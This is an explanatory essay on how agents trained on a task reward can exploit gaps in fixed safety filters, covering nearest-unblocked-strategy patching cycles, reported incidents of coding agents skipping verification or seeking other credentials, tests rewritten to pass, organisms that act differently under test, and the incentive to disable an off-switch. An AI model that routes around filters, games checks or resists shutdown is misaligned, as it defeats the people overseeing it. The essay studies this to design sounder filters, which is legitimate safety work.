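# Reward hacking of fixed safety filters, and why the risk grows with optimisation power

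## What a safety filter is and what reward hacking is

A safety filter is a component that checks each action an agent proposes before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. Engineers fit such filters to aircraft, drones, chatbots and coding assistants, often because nobody can verify the agent itself, while the filter is simple enough to test. Reward hacking occurs when a trained agent raises its measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Safety filters become open to reward hacking when an agent trains on a reward for its task alone and only the filter enforces safety. An unsafe action that scores well and gets past the filter then earns the same reward as doing the task properly.

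### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is any system that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a robot moving its joints or a language model running commands on a computer. At each step the environment is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to pick actions. A *reward* is a number that scores the result, and reinforcement learning uses trial and error to shift the policy towards actions with higher reward. The *primary reward* is the score for doing the task, with no term for safety. For a coding agent, it might be the share of tests that its program passes.

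The usual mathematical framework for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives a probability to each action in each state. Running it produces a series of rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, whose discounted sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … is the *return*. The value of the policy, J(π), is its average return, and the goal of training is to find a policy with a high J.

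### Three kinds of filter

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter as a function that takes the current state and a desired input and returns the actual input. In state s, the agent proposes action a and the world receives φ(s, a). If φ(s, a) = a, the filter has allowed the action. Otherwise it has replaced it, and blocking is the special case where the replacement is to do nothing or to refuse. In the paper's opening example, a human takes the agent's place. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system took the controls, levelled the wings and pulled up.

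The simplest filters are hand-written rules. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on a programmer's machine. A sample settings file from Anthropic blocks it from running any command that begins with "curl" (a program that fetches web addresses) and from reading the files where programmers keep passwords. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program around the model enforces these rules, so nothing in the model's instructions can loosen them.

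A chatbot's filter is more often a learned classifier. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a language model writes an answer and a second model scores how unsafe it looks. If the score reaches a cutoff, the user gets a refusal instead. The paper's experiments used Llama Guard 2 as the second model, with a cutoff of 0.5.

Robots need a filter that overrides the controller and keeps the machine moving. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, flew a small Crazyflie drone under a learned policy. Before each command took effect, their filter simulated the drone's motion some steps ahead. If the command would leave no safe path, the filter changed it just enough to leave one. Simply blocking the command would not work here, and the same can be true for language models. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025),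 in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of an AI system that causes a crash by refusing to steer a car heading for an obstacle at speed.

### The safe actions, the allowed actions and the gap

In any state, an action is safe only if it avoids failure now and leaves the system able to avoid it later. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver can stop it in time. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) takes the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and calls an action safe if it is certain to keep the system inside that set.

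The actions that the filter passes unchanged form a second set, the allowed actions. Ideally it would coincide with the set of safe ones. In practice the two overlap, and the *gap* is the part of the allowed set that lies outside the safe set: everything unsafe that the filter nevertheless passes. A filter with no gap is *sound*. (A filter that replaces actions must also choose safe replacements, or it will cause harm by itself.)

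A *false negative* is an unsafe action that the filter passes, so the gap is the set of all possible false negatives. A *false positive* is a safe action that the filter stops. Anthropic's sample rules can produce both. One rule blocks any file whose name starts with ".env.", including ".env.example", which is by convention a harmless template with no passwords in it. The rule against curl does not match a short Python script that fetches the same address. Whether the script runs depends on the user's other rules, which are often loose. OpenAI found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of users of Codex, its coding agent, allow every command that begins with "python", so for them the gap contains nearly anything a Python program can do.

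Learned classifiers also have gaps, but nobody can find them by reading a list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a classifier that checks the coding agent's riskier actions before they run. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from so few cases, and its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The two kinds of error trade off. The classifier has two stages, and the first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

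A filter's false-negative rate is easy to confuse with its gap. The gap depends only on the filter, but the rate also depends on which unsafe actions are attempted. For example, the same two-stage classifier missed 17% of the agent's real oversteps and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks. A filter can therefore have a low false-negative rate on one set of attempts and still have a large gap, if those attempts rarely fall within it.

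### Filters in training, filters at deployment, and filters that change

Engineers can apply a filter during training or add it only at deployment. Only a filter present during training can shape what the policy learns. Oh and colleagues treat such a filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action a, but the next state and the reward depend on the filtered action φ(s, a), so the agent trains on the reward r(s, φ(s, a)). It learns which proposals lead to high reward after filtering, without needing a description of the filter.

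Robot engineers want this adaptation. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a drone controller without the filter and switched the filter on afterwards, the drone followed its course badly. Controllers trained this way tend to push against the limits repeatedly while the filter corrects them, a jerky pattern that engineers call chattering. A controller trained with the filter, and with a deduction from its reward for each correction, flew more smoothly and followed the course better. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used no such deduction. They trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game against an opponent, with the filter built into the simulation. They kept the same filter for deployment so that the policy met the same dynamics in both places. Their robots won more often than those from eight rival methods.

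If the filter has a gap, though, the same process adapts the policy to it. Training raises the probability of actions that earn reward after filtering, and unsafe actions that the filter misses earn their full reward.

Training can't adapt an agent to a filter that is added only at deployment, but the finished agent can still search for actions that get past it. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the model receives the denial as a message and tries another route. The message includes an instruction to look for a safer path and not a way round the block, and the program hands over to a human after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Within those limits, the agent makes repeated attempts against the same filter.

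A *fixed filter* keeps the same rule or weights while the agent trains or searches. Most commercial filters change over a longer period. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such revision. The testing firm Apollo Research supplied attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it. The classifier's miss rate across those attacks and a second set that Anthropic had never had access to fell from 12% to 7%. A filter that improves every few months is still fixed for an agent that makes all its attempts in one afternoon.

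### Reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) popularised the term "reward hacking" in AI safety. It describes an objective with a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may shut off its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. If it is rewarded for using up cleaning supplies, which normally goes along with cleaning, it may pour bleach down the drain. The paper also notes that the agent may be powerful, while the reward function is "a static object" that cannot respond to attempts to game it. The same imbalance applies to fixed safety filters.

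Trained language models provide clearer examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a model an arithmetic puzzle and rewards it when a test file returns success. A separate check, which the model can't see, compares the answer with the original puzzle. The model can get the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test file so that it always returns success. In the second case, the measured reward is 1 and the real reward is 0.

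Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Take two reward functions, a *proxy* that training uses and a *true* reward that captures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. For example, suppose a householder values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1.

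Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards counts as unhackable under this definition only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. They concede that the definition may be too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never come near the policies that the two rewards rank differently. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) set a more practical threshold. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call a proxy hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the base policy.

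### A task reward behind a filter is a hackable proxy

Both definitions apply to an agent behind a filter. The proxy is the primary reward for the action that takes effect after filtering, r(s, φ(s, a)). The true reward is the proxy minus a large loss if that action is unsafe. For example, a coding agent may need a customer's record to do its task well. A rule stops its file-reading tool from opening the protected file, but the user has allowed all Python commands. The rewards below are invented, with a loss of 100 for an unsafe action.

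| Proposed action | Safe? | Filter | Reward after filtering | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user for access and wait | yes | allows | 6 | 6 |
| Finish the task without the record | yes | allows | 5 | 5 |
| Open the protected file with the file tool | no | blocks | 0 | 0 |
| Open the same file with a Python script | no | allows | 9 | −91 |

An agent that switches from asking the user to running the script raises its filtered reward from 6 to 9 but lowers its true reward from 6 to −91. This pair of rewards is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. It is also hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the base policy is to ask, because running the script earns the highest filtered reward.

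If running the script instead earns a reward of only 2, the best policy by the filtered reward is to ask every time, and an agent that maximises that reward perfectly does no harm. The stricter definition still counts the pair as hackable. An agent that asks nine times in ten and runs the script the tenth time averages 5.6 after filtering, which is more than the 5 for finishing without the record, but its true reward averages −4.4. So a gap nearly always makes the filtered reward hackable under the stricter definition, but the serious case also requires an action in the gap with a higher filtered reward than the best safe alternative.

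Without the gap, the last two columns match for every action. The two rewards then rank all policies the same way, so no change of policy can raise one and lower the other. The primary reward may still be a bad measure of the task, but safety filters are not meant to correct that.

### The agent's own exploits and other people's tricks

People also attack filters on purpose. A user may word a request so that a chatbot's classifier misses it, or an attacker may plant instructions in a web page that a coding agent will read. Reward hacking doesn't require anyone to want an unsafe result, because training or search on the primary reward can, on its own, lead to unsafe results that the filter misses. The argument about fixed filters concerns only reward hacking.

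Anthropic's incident log has examples that look like reward hacking. One agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips verification. Another agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and does not trace it to the rewards used in training, so these examples don't establish its cause.

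The firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested behind the classifier. A filter could do that well against attackers and still often fail to block unsafe actions that the agent comes up with while pursuing its own task. The 17% miss rate is more relevant to those failures, because those 52 actions were the agent's own.

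## The argument that a blocked agent takes the next best unsafe action

When a filter blocks an agent's best plan, the agent turns to the best plan that remains. The argument that this one will often be unsafe too has five premises:

1. The agent ranks actions by primary reward alone.
2. Some unsafe action pays more than the best safe one.
3. The filter allows at least one such action.
4. Training or planning can find it.
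5. The filter does not change in response.

If all five hold, the agent takes an unsafe action that the filter allows.

Let r(a) be the primary reward of action a, and let m be the reward of the best safe action that the filter allows. Premises 2 and 3 imply that some action in the gap has r(a) > m. An agent that ranks by r alone and has found this action will prefer it to every safe action the filter allows. It will make the same choice next time if the filter stays the same. False positives add to the problem because m falls when the filter mistakenly blocks the best safe action, and unsafe actions with rewards below the old m can then exceed the new one.

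Premise 3 can be true only if premise 2 is. Changing the task's reward can make premise 2 false, while premise 3 also depends on the quality of the filter.

More optimisation power most directly affects premise 4, because an agent that tries more candidates is more likely to find one in the gap. It can also affect premises 2 and 3 if it widens the agent's range of actions. An agent that picks from a list of mapped routes has fewer unsafe options than one that can also edit the map. The wider range may also contain better safe actions, so premise 2 doesn't automatically become more likely. Premises 1 and 5 depend on how people train the agent and maintain the filter.

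*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) presents a much stronger claim, that any restriction on a sufficiently powerful agent's actions will fail by default. The agent could get people or organisations to act for it, build tools or copies of itself that the restriction doesn't cover, disable the restriction, or do something its designers never foresaw. The claim is part of a longer argument, on which the paper takes no side. The five premises require only that a particular filter misses one high-reward action, and they don't settle whether every filter misses one.

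### A delivery agent with three plans

Suppose a delivery agent is choosing a route, and its primary reward depends on speed. Plan A goes through a pedestrian zone and earns 10. Plan B uses a nearby lane where people also walk and earns 9.5. Plan C takes a longer route away from pedestrians and earns 7. The filter blocks routes through places marked on the map as pedestrian zones, but nobody has marked the lane.

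| Plan | Safe? | Reward | No filter | A blocked | A and B blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pedestrian zone | no | 10 | **chosen** | blocked | blocked |
| B: nearby lane | no | 9.5 | available | **chosen** | blocked |
| B′: same lane, entered halfway along | no | 9.4 | available | available | **chosen** |
| C: long way round | yes | 7 | available | available | available |

Without a filter, the agent takes plan A. When the filter blocks A, the agent takes plan B, the lane, because it earns 9.5 and the alternative earns 7. The operator notices and adds a rule that blocks plan B by detecting the turn at the top of the lane. The agent then takes a route that joins the lane halfway along, which doesn't match the rule and earns 9.4. The two rules have reduced the agent's reward by 0.6, and it is still driving among pedestrians.

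The agent chooses Plan C only when the filter blocks every unsafe plan that earns more than 7. If there were unsafe variants earning 9.4, 9.3 and so on down to 7.1, the operator would need 24 more rules of this kind. A single rule against all routes where people walk would also work, but only if the filter could recognise such routes, and its inability to do so caused the original problem.

The operator can also learn something from the rewards. Switching to the safe route would have lowered the agent's reward by 3 points, so a drop of only 0.5 after the first block suggests that the agent found a close substitute for the blocked action.

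### Nearest unblocked strategy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an agent whose criterion ranks X highest. If programmers add a penalty meant to exclude X, the next best option may be whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty, because X's close neighbours tend to share the features that made it score highly. Yudkowsky was writing about penalties inside the agent's own objective, but an external filter has the same effect on the ranking if it removes X and leaves its neighbours available.

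His main example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers attach a penalty of 100 to that. The AI considers cocaine instead, and they penalise every drug on the prohibited list. It starts planning research into a new drug that isn't on the list. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and the AI proposes having a separate machine do it, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign to make people want heroin. Once they penalise that, it goes back to taking out the rubbish and all seems well. Later, when the programmers can no longer edit it, it considers altering people's brains directly.

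This sequence continues because each penalty misses similar misbehaviour that the programmers haven't seen or imagined, and because the AI's options keep growing. In Yudkowsky's notation, the AI in round i maximises a utility function Uᵢ, and its best available option Xᵢ turns out to be bad. The programmers add a penalty Pᵢ, giving a new function Uᵢ₊₁ whose best available option looks fine. Then the range of options widens, and the new best option, Xᵢ₊₁, lies just outside what Pᵢ covers. Good behaviour after a patch may therefore mean only that the AI can't yet reach the next similar misbehaviour.

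This is why patching may help only briefly, even though it makes premise 5 false. The filter changes only after someone notices the latest unsafe action, and the change may cover little beyond that action.

Yudkowsky expects the problem only when the agent is searching for whatever meets its criterion, the domain is too rich for anyone to list the relevant alternatives, and the designers cannot specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. If a program is forbidden to play in the centre, anyone can check that no other square is strategically almost the same. Chess is far richer, but a program can have an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of a good position. For richer tasks, he recommends whitelisting, which means listing the strategies an agent may use instead of the ones it may not. In the delivery example, the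 operator would approve particular streets, and the agent could not use the lane until someone had checked it.

In a comment on the page, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, broadly accepted the reasoning but doubted that it would describe real systems. He thought people were unlikely ever to build a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the design "looks totally doomed". However, an agent that trains only on its task behind a hand-patched filter comes very close to that design.

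The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, applies the same worry to an AI with its own scruples, such as an aversion to lying. It may find a way to seize power without lying. He worries most about AIs with so many routes to power that many remain after their scruples rule some out. He is less worried about AIs of intermediate ability, because developers can also limit their options. In the delivery example, this is like a small town with only two short cuts, where the operator could soon block both.

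### Patches and new loopholes in practice

People were repeatedly patching loopholes that programs exploited long before modern AI. In 1981, the program Eurisko designed a fleet for a tournament of a naval wargame whose rules filled three books. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, reported that it won with slow, heavily armoured ships and almost no large weapons. The organisers then changed the rules, for example by banning the repair of damaged ships. Eurisko won again in 1982, with a fleet mostly of very fast, unarmoured ships. Some of its tricks had nothing to do with naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. According to a passage from Lenat in the comments on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*,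 one set of rule changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated".

Drug laws closely match Yudkowsky's example. *Identification of LSD analogs, 1cP-AL-LAD, 1cP-MIPLA, 1V-LSD and LSZ in sheet products*, a forensic chemistry paper, describes a "cat-and-mouse" game in which banning a drug leads to slightly altered compounds. Several of the new compounds are LSD with an extra chemical group that the body removes.

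In 2016 Germany tried a broader patch, a law that covers combinations of structural features instead of single substances. *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* reports that synthetic cannabinoids then appeared with unusual "tails", one of the structural parts the law describes. But it also notes that fewer new drugs of all kinds have been reported to Europe's monitoring agency, and attributes this mainly to changes in the law. Broader patches seem to leave fewer unblocked alternatives, but they don't remove them all.

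Language models show the same pattern under more controlled conditions. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with their later amendments removed. One concerned airline tickets and rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. A model proposed strategies and was trained on their scores, without being told to look for loopholes. Whenever it exploited a loophole, the system added a written patch to the rules, and any later strategy that broke a patch earned nothing.

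In the 32 systems based on real regulations, the trained model's strategies matched 61% of the amendments that regulators had needed. The untrained model, given its own growing list of patches, matched 43%. Liu and colleagues then extended training on five systems from 10 rounds to 100. Scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. In the systems for drug patents and credit cards, it kept using the original trick and adapted it to the wording of the patches.

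The early peak suggests that the patches removed some of the most profitable exploits, much as the delivery agent's reward falls with each block. Another language model simulated the consequences of these strategies, so the results don't show how much damage they would do in the real world. The reward also included a bonus for beating the best score so far, which encouraged the model to keep exploring.

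### Why no hostility is needed

Unlike drug makers, who know the law and set out to avoid it, an agent doesn't have to intend to get around a fixed filter. An earlier version of Yudkowsky's page on the forum LessWrong stresses that the agent "is not secretly an evil genie" with a hidden taste for what the programmers forbade. When the filter removes the top option from the agent's ranking, the next one takes its place. The delivery agent doesn't need to know that there is a filter, or what a pedestrian is.

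An experiment with simulated evolution shows that this can happen without any understanding. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how the biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations, from evolving to copy themselves faster. He set the system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent. In effect, this test was a safety filter and copying speed was the reward.

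The copying rates stayed level at first and then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying themselves. They passed the test and then copied quickly outside it. When he changed the test inputs to match the random ones in the normal environment, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors could still speed up afterwards.

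Mutation supplied variants at random, the filter deleted those it detected, and the fastest of the rest multiplied, without any organism planning it. Ofria's third fix worked. He tracked copying rates along each family line directly in the normal environment and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. His first two filters had relied on a separate test, which organisms could pass while still copying fast outside it.

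### Armstrong's reply: patches as evidence

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that an agent could learn from its patches. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and the owner goes on to add rules for red, black and mauve-turquoise vases. A better robot would infer from what these rules have in common that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong hoped that an agent could generalise much further. Given rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people, it might work out that it shouldn't imprison small children.

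A patch discourages other unsafe actions only if the agent cares about the patch's purpose. An agent that ranks actions by primary reward alone learns from the first block only that the blocked action no longer earns reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion about a robot that a human can switch off. If the robot takes its reward function for granted, it has an incentive to disable the switch, unless the human is perfectly rational. The robot has a reason to keep the switch only if it is uncertain how valuable the outcome is and treats the human's actions as information about that value.

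Suppose the delivery agent has this kind of uncertainty after plan A is blocked. It assigns probability p to people objecting to any route with pedestrians, and it counts a loss of 100 for taking such a route if they do. The lane is now worth 9.5 − 100p to the agent, and the long way round is still worth 7, so it chooses the safe route whenever p is above 0.025. A slight suspicion is enough, but the hard part is getting an agent to count the loss at all. Armstrong's reply therefore rejects premise 1, because it makes safety part of what the agent ranks plans by.

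The agent must also learn the right rule from its examples. Armstrong asked whether people could supply enough varied examples, and whether the agent might learn to manipulate the human instead. A commenter on his post argued that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule that lists vase colours. Another commenter pointed out that this fails when the wrong rule is simpler. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest theory is that reward comes from the button. Armstrong later wrote in the comments that he no longer really agreed with the post.

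An agent also can't learn from a fixed filter's verdicts alone whether the right rule is "avoid pedestrians" or "avoid whatever the filter detects". Both rules explain why the filter blocked plan A, and they differ only on unsafe actions that the filter fails to detect and so never blocks. The agent needs other evidence, such as a person objecting to the lane.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested a version of the idea with language models in small grid worlds. The model planned its moves, received an unexplained warning at each dangerous step, and wrote rules for itself after every three attempts. In one world, a box stood between the agent and its goal. Pushing the box straight down earned a visible reward of 45 but left the box stuck in a corner, so the true score was only 35. A slightly longer path avoided this and scored 43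 on both measures. With warnings, the models typically learned to take the longer path within three rounds. One wrote that certain squares were dangerous to enter from the north, a rule more general than any single warning. When Gallego withheld the warnings and let a model reflect on its reward alone, it pushed the box into the corner for the reward of 45 and wrote itself the rule "Never move away from the goal's direction."

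These agents had much better evidence than a filter with a gap provides, because their warnings came from the true score and caught every danger. Gallego also added false alarms on up to half of the safe steps, which lowered average performance by 15%. But Gallego never removed a true warning, so the experiments did not test the delivery agent's situation, in which it would get no warning in the lane.

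### When the argument does not apply

The argument fails if a safe action has the highest reward of those left unblocked, since premise 2 is then false. If a new road raised plan C's reward to 9.8, blocking plan A would be enough, because the lane's reward is only 9.5. If the road raised plan C's reward above 10, the agent would choose it even without a filter. The argument also fails if no unsafe action increases the reward. For example, a chatbot rewarded only for giving a shop's correct opening hours may gain nothing from a dangerous answer. It might still give one by mistake or because a user tricked it, but its reward wouldn't encourage it to.

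In these cases, stronger optimisation can make an agent safer. One of Gallego's grid worlds contains an item worth 5 points that makes most of the agent's later moves random. Taking it earns a total of about 1, while avoiding it earns 44. Models that reflected on their reward alone learned to avoid the item after one round, and models that couldn't learn between attempts kept taking it. An agent that optimises badly may still act unsafely. In a boat race where the safe direction earned 10 and the unsafe one −5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went the safe way by default, but in its median run it ended up going the unsafe way after reflecting on reward alone.

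Premise 1 is open to doubt because some learning methods may not teach an agent to rank actions by reward after filtering. A joint reward is meant to make this premise false by adding safety to the ranking. Premise 3 is false for a filter with no gap, such as the perfect filter that Oh and colleagues define. How often premise 4 holds depends on how quickly more search raises the chance of finding a gap, and on whether stronger agents exploit filters more in practice. Premise 5 fails if people can find and close gaps faster than the agent finds them.

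## Filters that let nothing unsafe through

A sound filter makes premise 3 false, so the argument fails however powerful the agent is. Control engineers can build such filters for machines whose motion they can model well. They start from failure and work backwards to find every state from which failure can no longer be avoided, rather than trying to list dangerous actions.

### Working backwards from failure

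The engineer first marks the failure states, such as a collision, and then marks any state in which every available action might lead to a marked state. The engineer repeats this second step until it adds nothing new. The unmarked states form the *safe set*, and from each of them at least one action is certain to keep the system in the set. The filter allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in the safe set. Otherwise it substitutes an action that passes this test. A system that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it.

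The repeated step catches actions that look harmless but make a later failure unavoidable, such as speeding towards a nearby wall. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a similar, hypothetical filter for a chatbot. It would change the chatbot's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before anyone was harmed.

Many engineers use a graded version of the same calculation. They give each state a margin ℓ(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in a failure state. The safety value of a state is then

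V(s) = max over policies of (the lowest margin ℓ reached at any later time).

If V(s) is negative, even the most careful policy ends in failure, so the safe set consists of the states where V(s) is at least zero. The filter takes its replacement actions from the policy that achieves the maximum. But according to Oh and colleagues, calculating V exactly doesn't scale beyond six continuous dimensions, and the simulated car in their experiments has at least 40. For larger systems, engineers have to approximate V with a neural network or simulate the machine's motion before each action.

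### Shields built from a specification

Computer scientists developed a version called shielding, which derives the filter from a written specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and once the inflow valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. They write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Shielding also requires an *abstraction*, a simplified model of how the tank can behave. In this model, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litres a second flow out.

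An algorithm then treats safety as a game in which the environment picks any behaviour the abstraction permits, the controller picks an action, and the controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. The shield disables every action after which the controller could no longer guarantee a win. For the tank, it forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. Opening the valve at 93 litres leaves at most 99, but opening it at 94 could fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3. The calculation doesn't use the reward, so however hard a learning agent searches for the cheapest way to heat the water, it can't make the tank overflow if the abstraction is right.

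When outcomes depend partly on chance, a shield may be unable to guarantee safety, so it limits risk instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that calculates the risk of each action in each state. In the paper's sample code, the shield allows an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps is at most 5%. The calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, but an agent that maximises reward may take another 5% risk at the next step. If it takes 25 such risks and they are independent, its chance of failure is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

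The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the total probability that an agent breaks the specification over a whole run. Each risky choice uses up part of this allowance. The agent may still use all of it if that earns more reward, but it can't exceed it.

### Why a perfect filter costs no reward

A filter that blocks everything is sound but useless, so it also matters how much reward the agent loses. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not reduce the agent's reward in the long run. They study a Markov decision process with a set of failure states, in which the probability of ever failing must be exactly zero. A filter φ is perfect if, in every state s of the safe set, φ(s, a) is safe for any action a the agent proposes, and φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe. The second condition rules out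 false positives, which soundness alone allows.

The theorem has three parts. First, the system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever algorithm produces the policies. Second, any algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges behind the filter. Third, if a policy's return behind the filter is within ε of the best possible there, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

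The proof of the last part compares two equations. Behind the filter, the best achievable value V of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × the average of V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. For an agent that may choose only safe actions, the equation is

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × the average of V(s′)].

The filter never returns an unsafe action and returns each safe action unchanged, so as a runs through all possible proposals, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions. The two maxima are therefore equal. Since γ is below 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values match in every state.

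The same reasoning applies when the filter has a gap, except that the first maximum then also covers the unsafe actions the filter lets through. An algorithm that converges on the best policy will take those actions wherever they lead to more reward. Convergence, which is desirable behind a perfect filter, therefore makes premise 4 true when the filter has a gap.

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a car drove to a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the other, it earned reward for circling quickly near a marked line without hitting the wall. They compared two filters. One used a neural network's estimate of the safety value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a cautious backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop. This second filter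 is sound because a stopped car is certain to be safe in these tasks.

Across five training runs per task, the car never broke a safety rule with the sound filter. It broke some with the neural network's filter, though fewer than with either of two standard training methods without a filter. With the sound filter, the car earned about as much reward in the goal task as with ordinary training, and in the circling task it earned more and learned faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped in the circling task because fast circling often leads to the wall, and the filter kept the car from wasting its training on crashes.

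### From a simulated car to a language agent

A simulated car satisfies the theorem's assumptions fairly easily, but several of them look doubtful for an agent that acts through language, code and people.

| Assumption | Simulated car | Agent using language, code and people |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards are bounded | holds | usually holds, for example if the reward is the share of tests passed |
| The environment's rules and the rewards never change | holds | rarely holds, because software gets updates and people adapt |
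| Every run starts in the safe set | holds, because the car starts clear of obstacles | uncertain, because a password may already have leaked |
| The safe set isn't empty | holds, because the car can stop | doubtful if safety must be certain |
| A perfect filter exists | a sound one does | only for narrow definitions of harm |

The definition's biggest problem is that it requires certainty, so even a very unlikely bad result makes an action unsafe. A language agent has no fallback that is always available, as stopping is for a car. A reader could do something harmful with almost any message, and silence can also do harm when someone needs help. Read literally, the definition may leave such an agent with no safe actions.

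The filter also needs information about the state of the world, which text describes only partly. Pandya and colleagues defined a safe set over text descriptions and trained a small language model to estimate it. In a driving simulation described in words, the trained model crashed or left the road in 18.8% of runs, compared with 13.2% for a version with direct access to the car's true position. The text-based model also overestimated its ability to recover, flagging only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy failed to save the car.

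The filter did worse in another test, where it could only give written advice to a simulated driver played by a second language model. Its advice reduced failures from 55% of drives to 25%. When the simulated driver followed only advice that seemed urgent, failures fell only from 68% to 57%, even though the researchers had supplied the filter with the correct move. The training method also needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm has happened, which most tasks for language agents lack.

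### Rules that code can enforce

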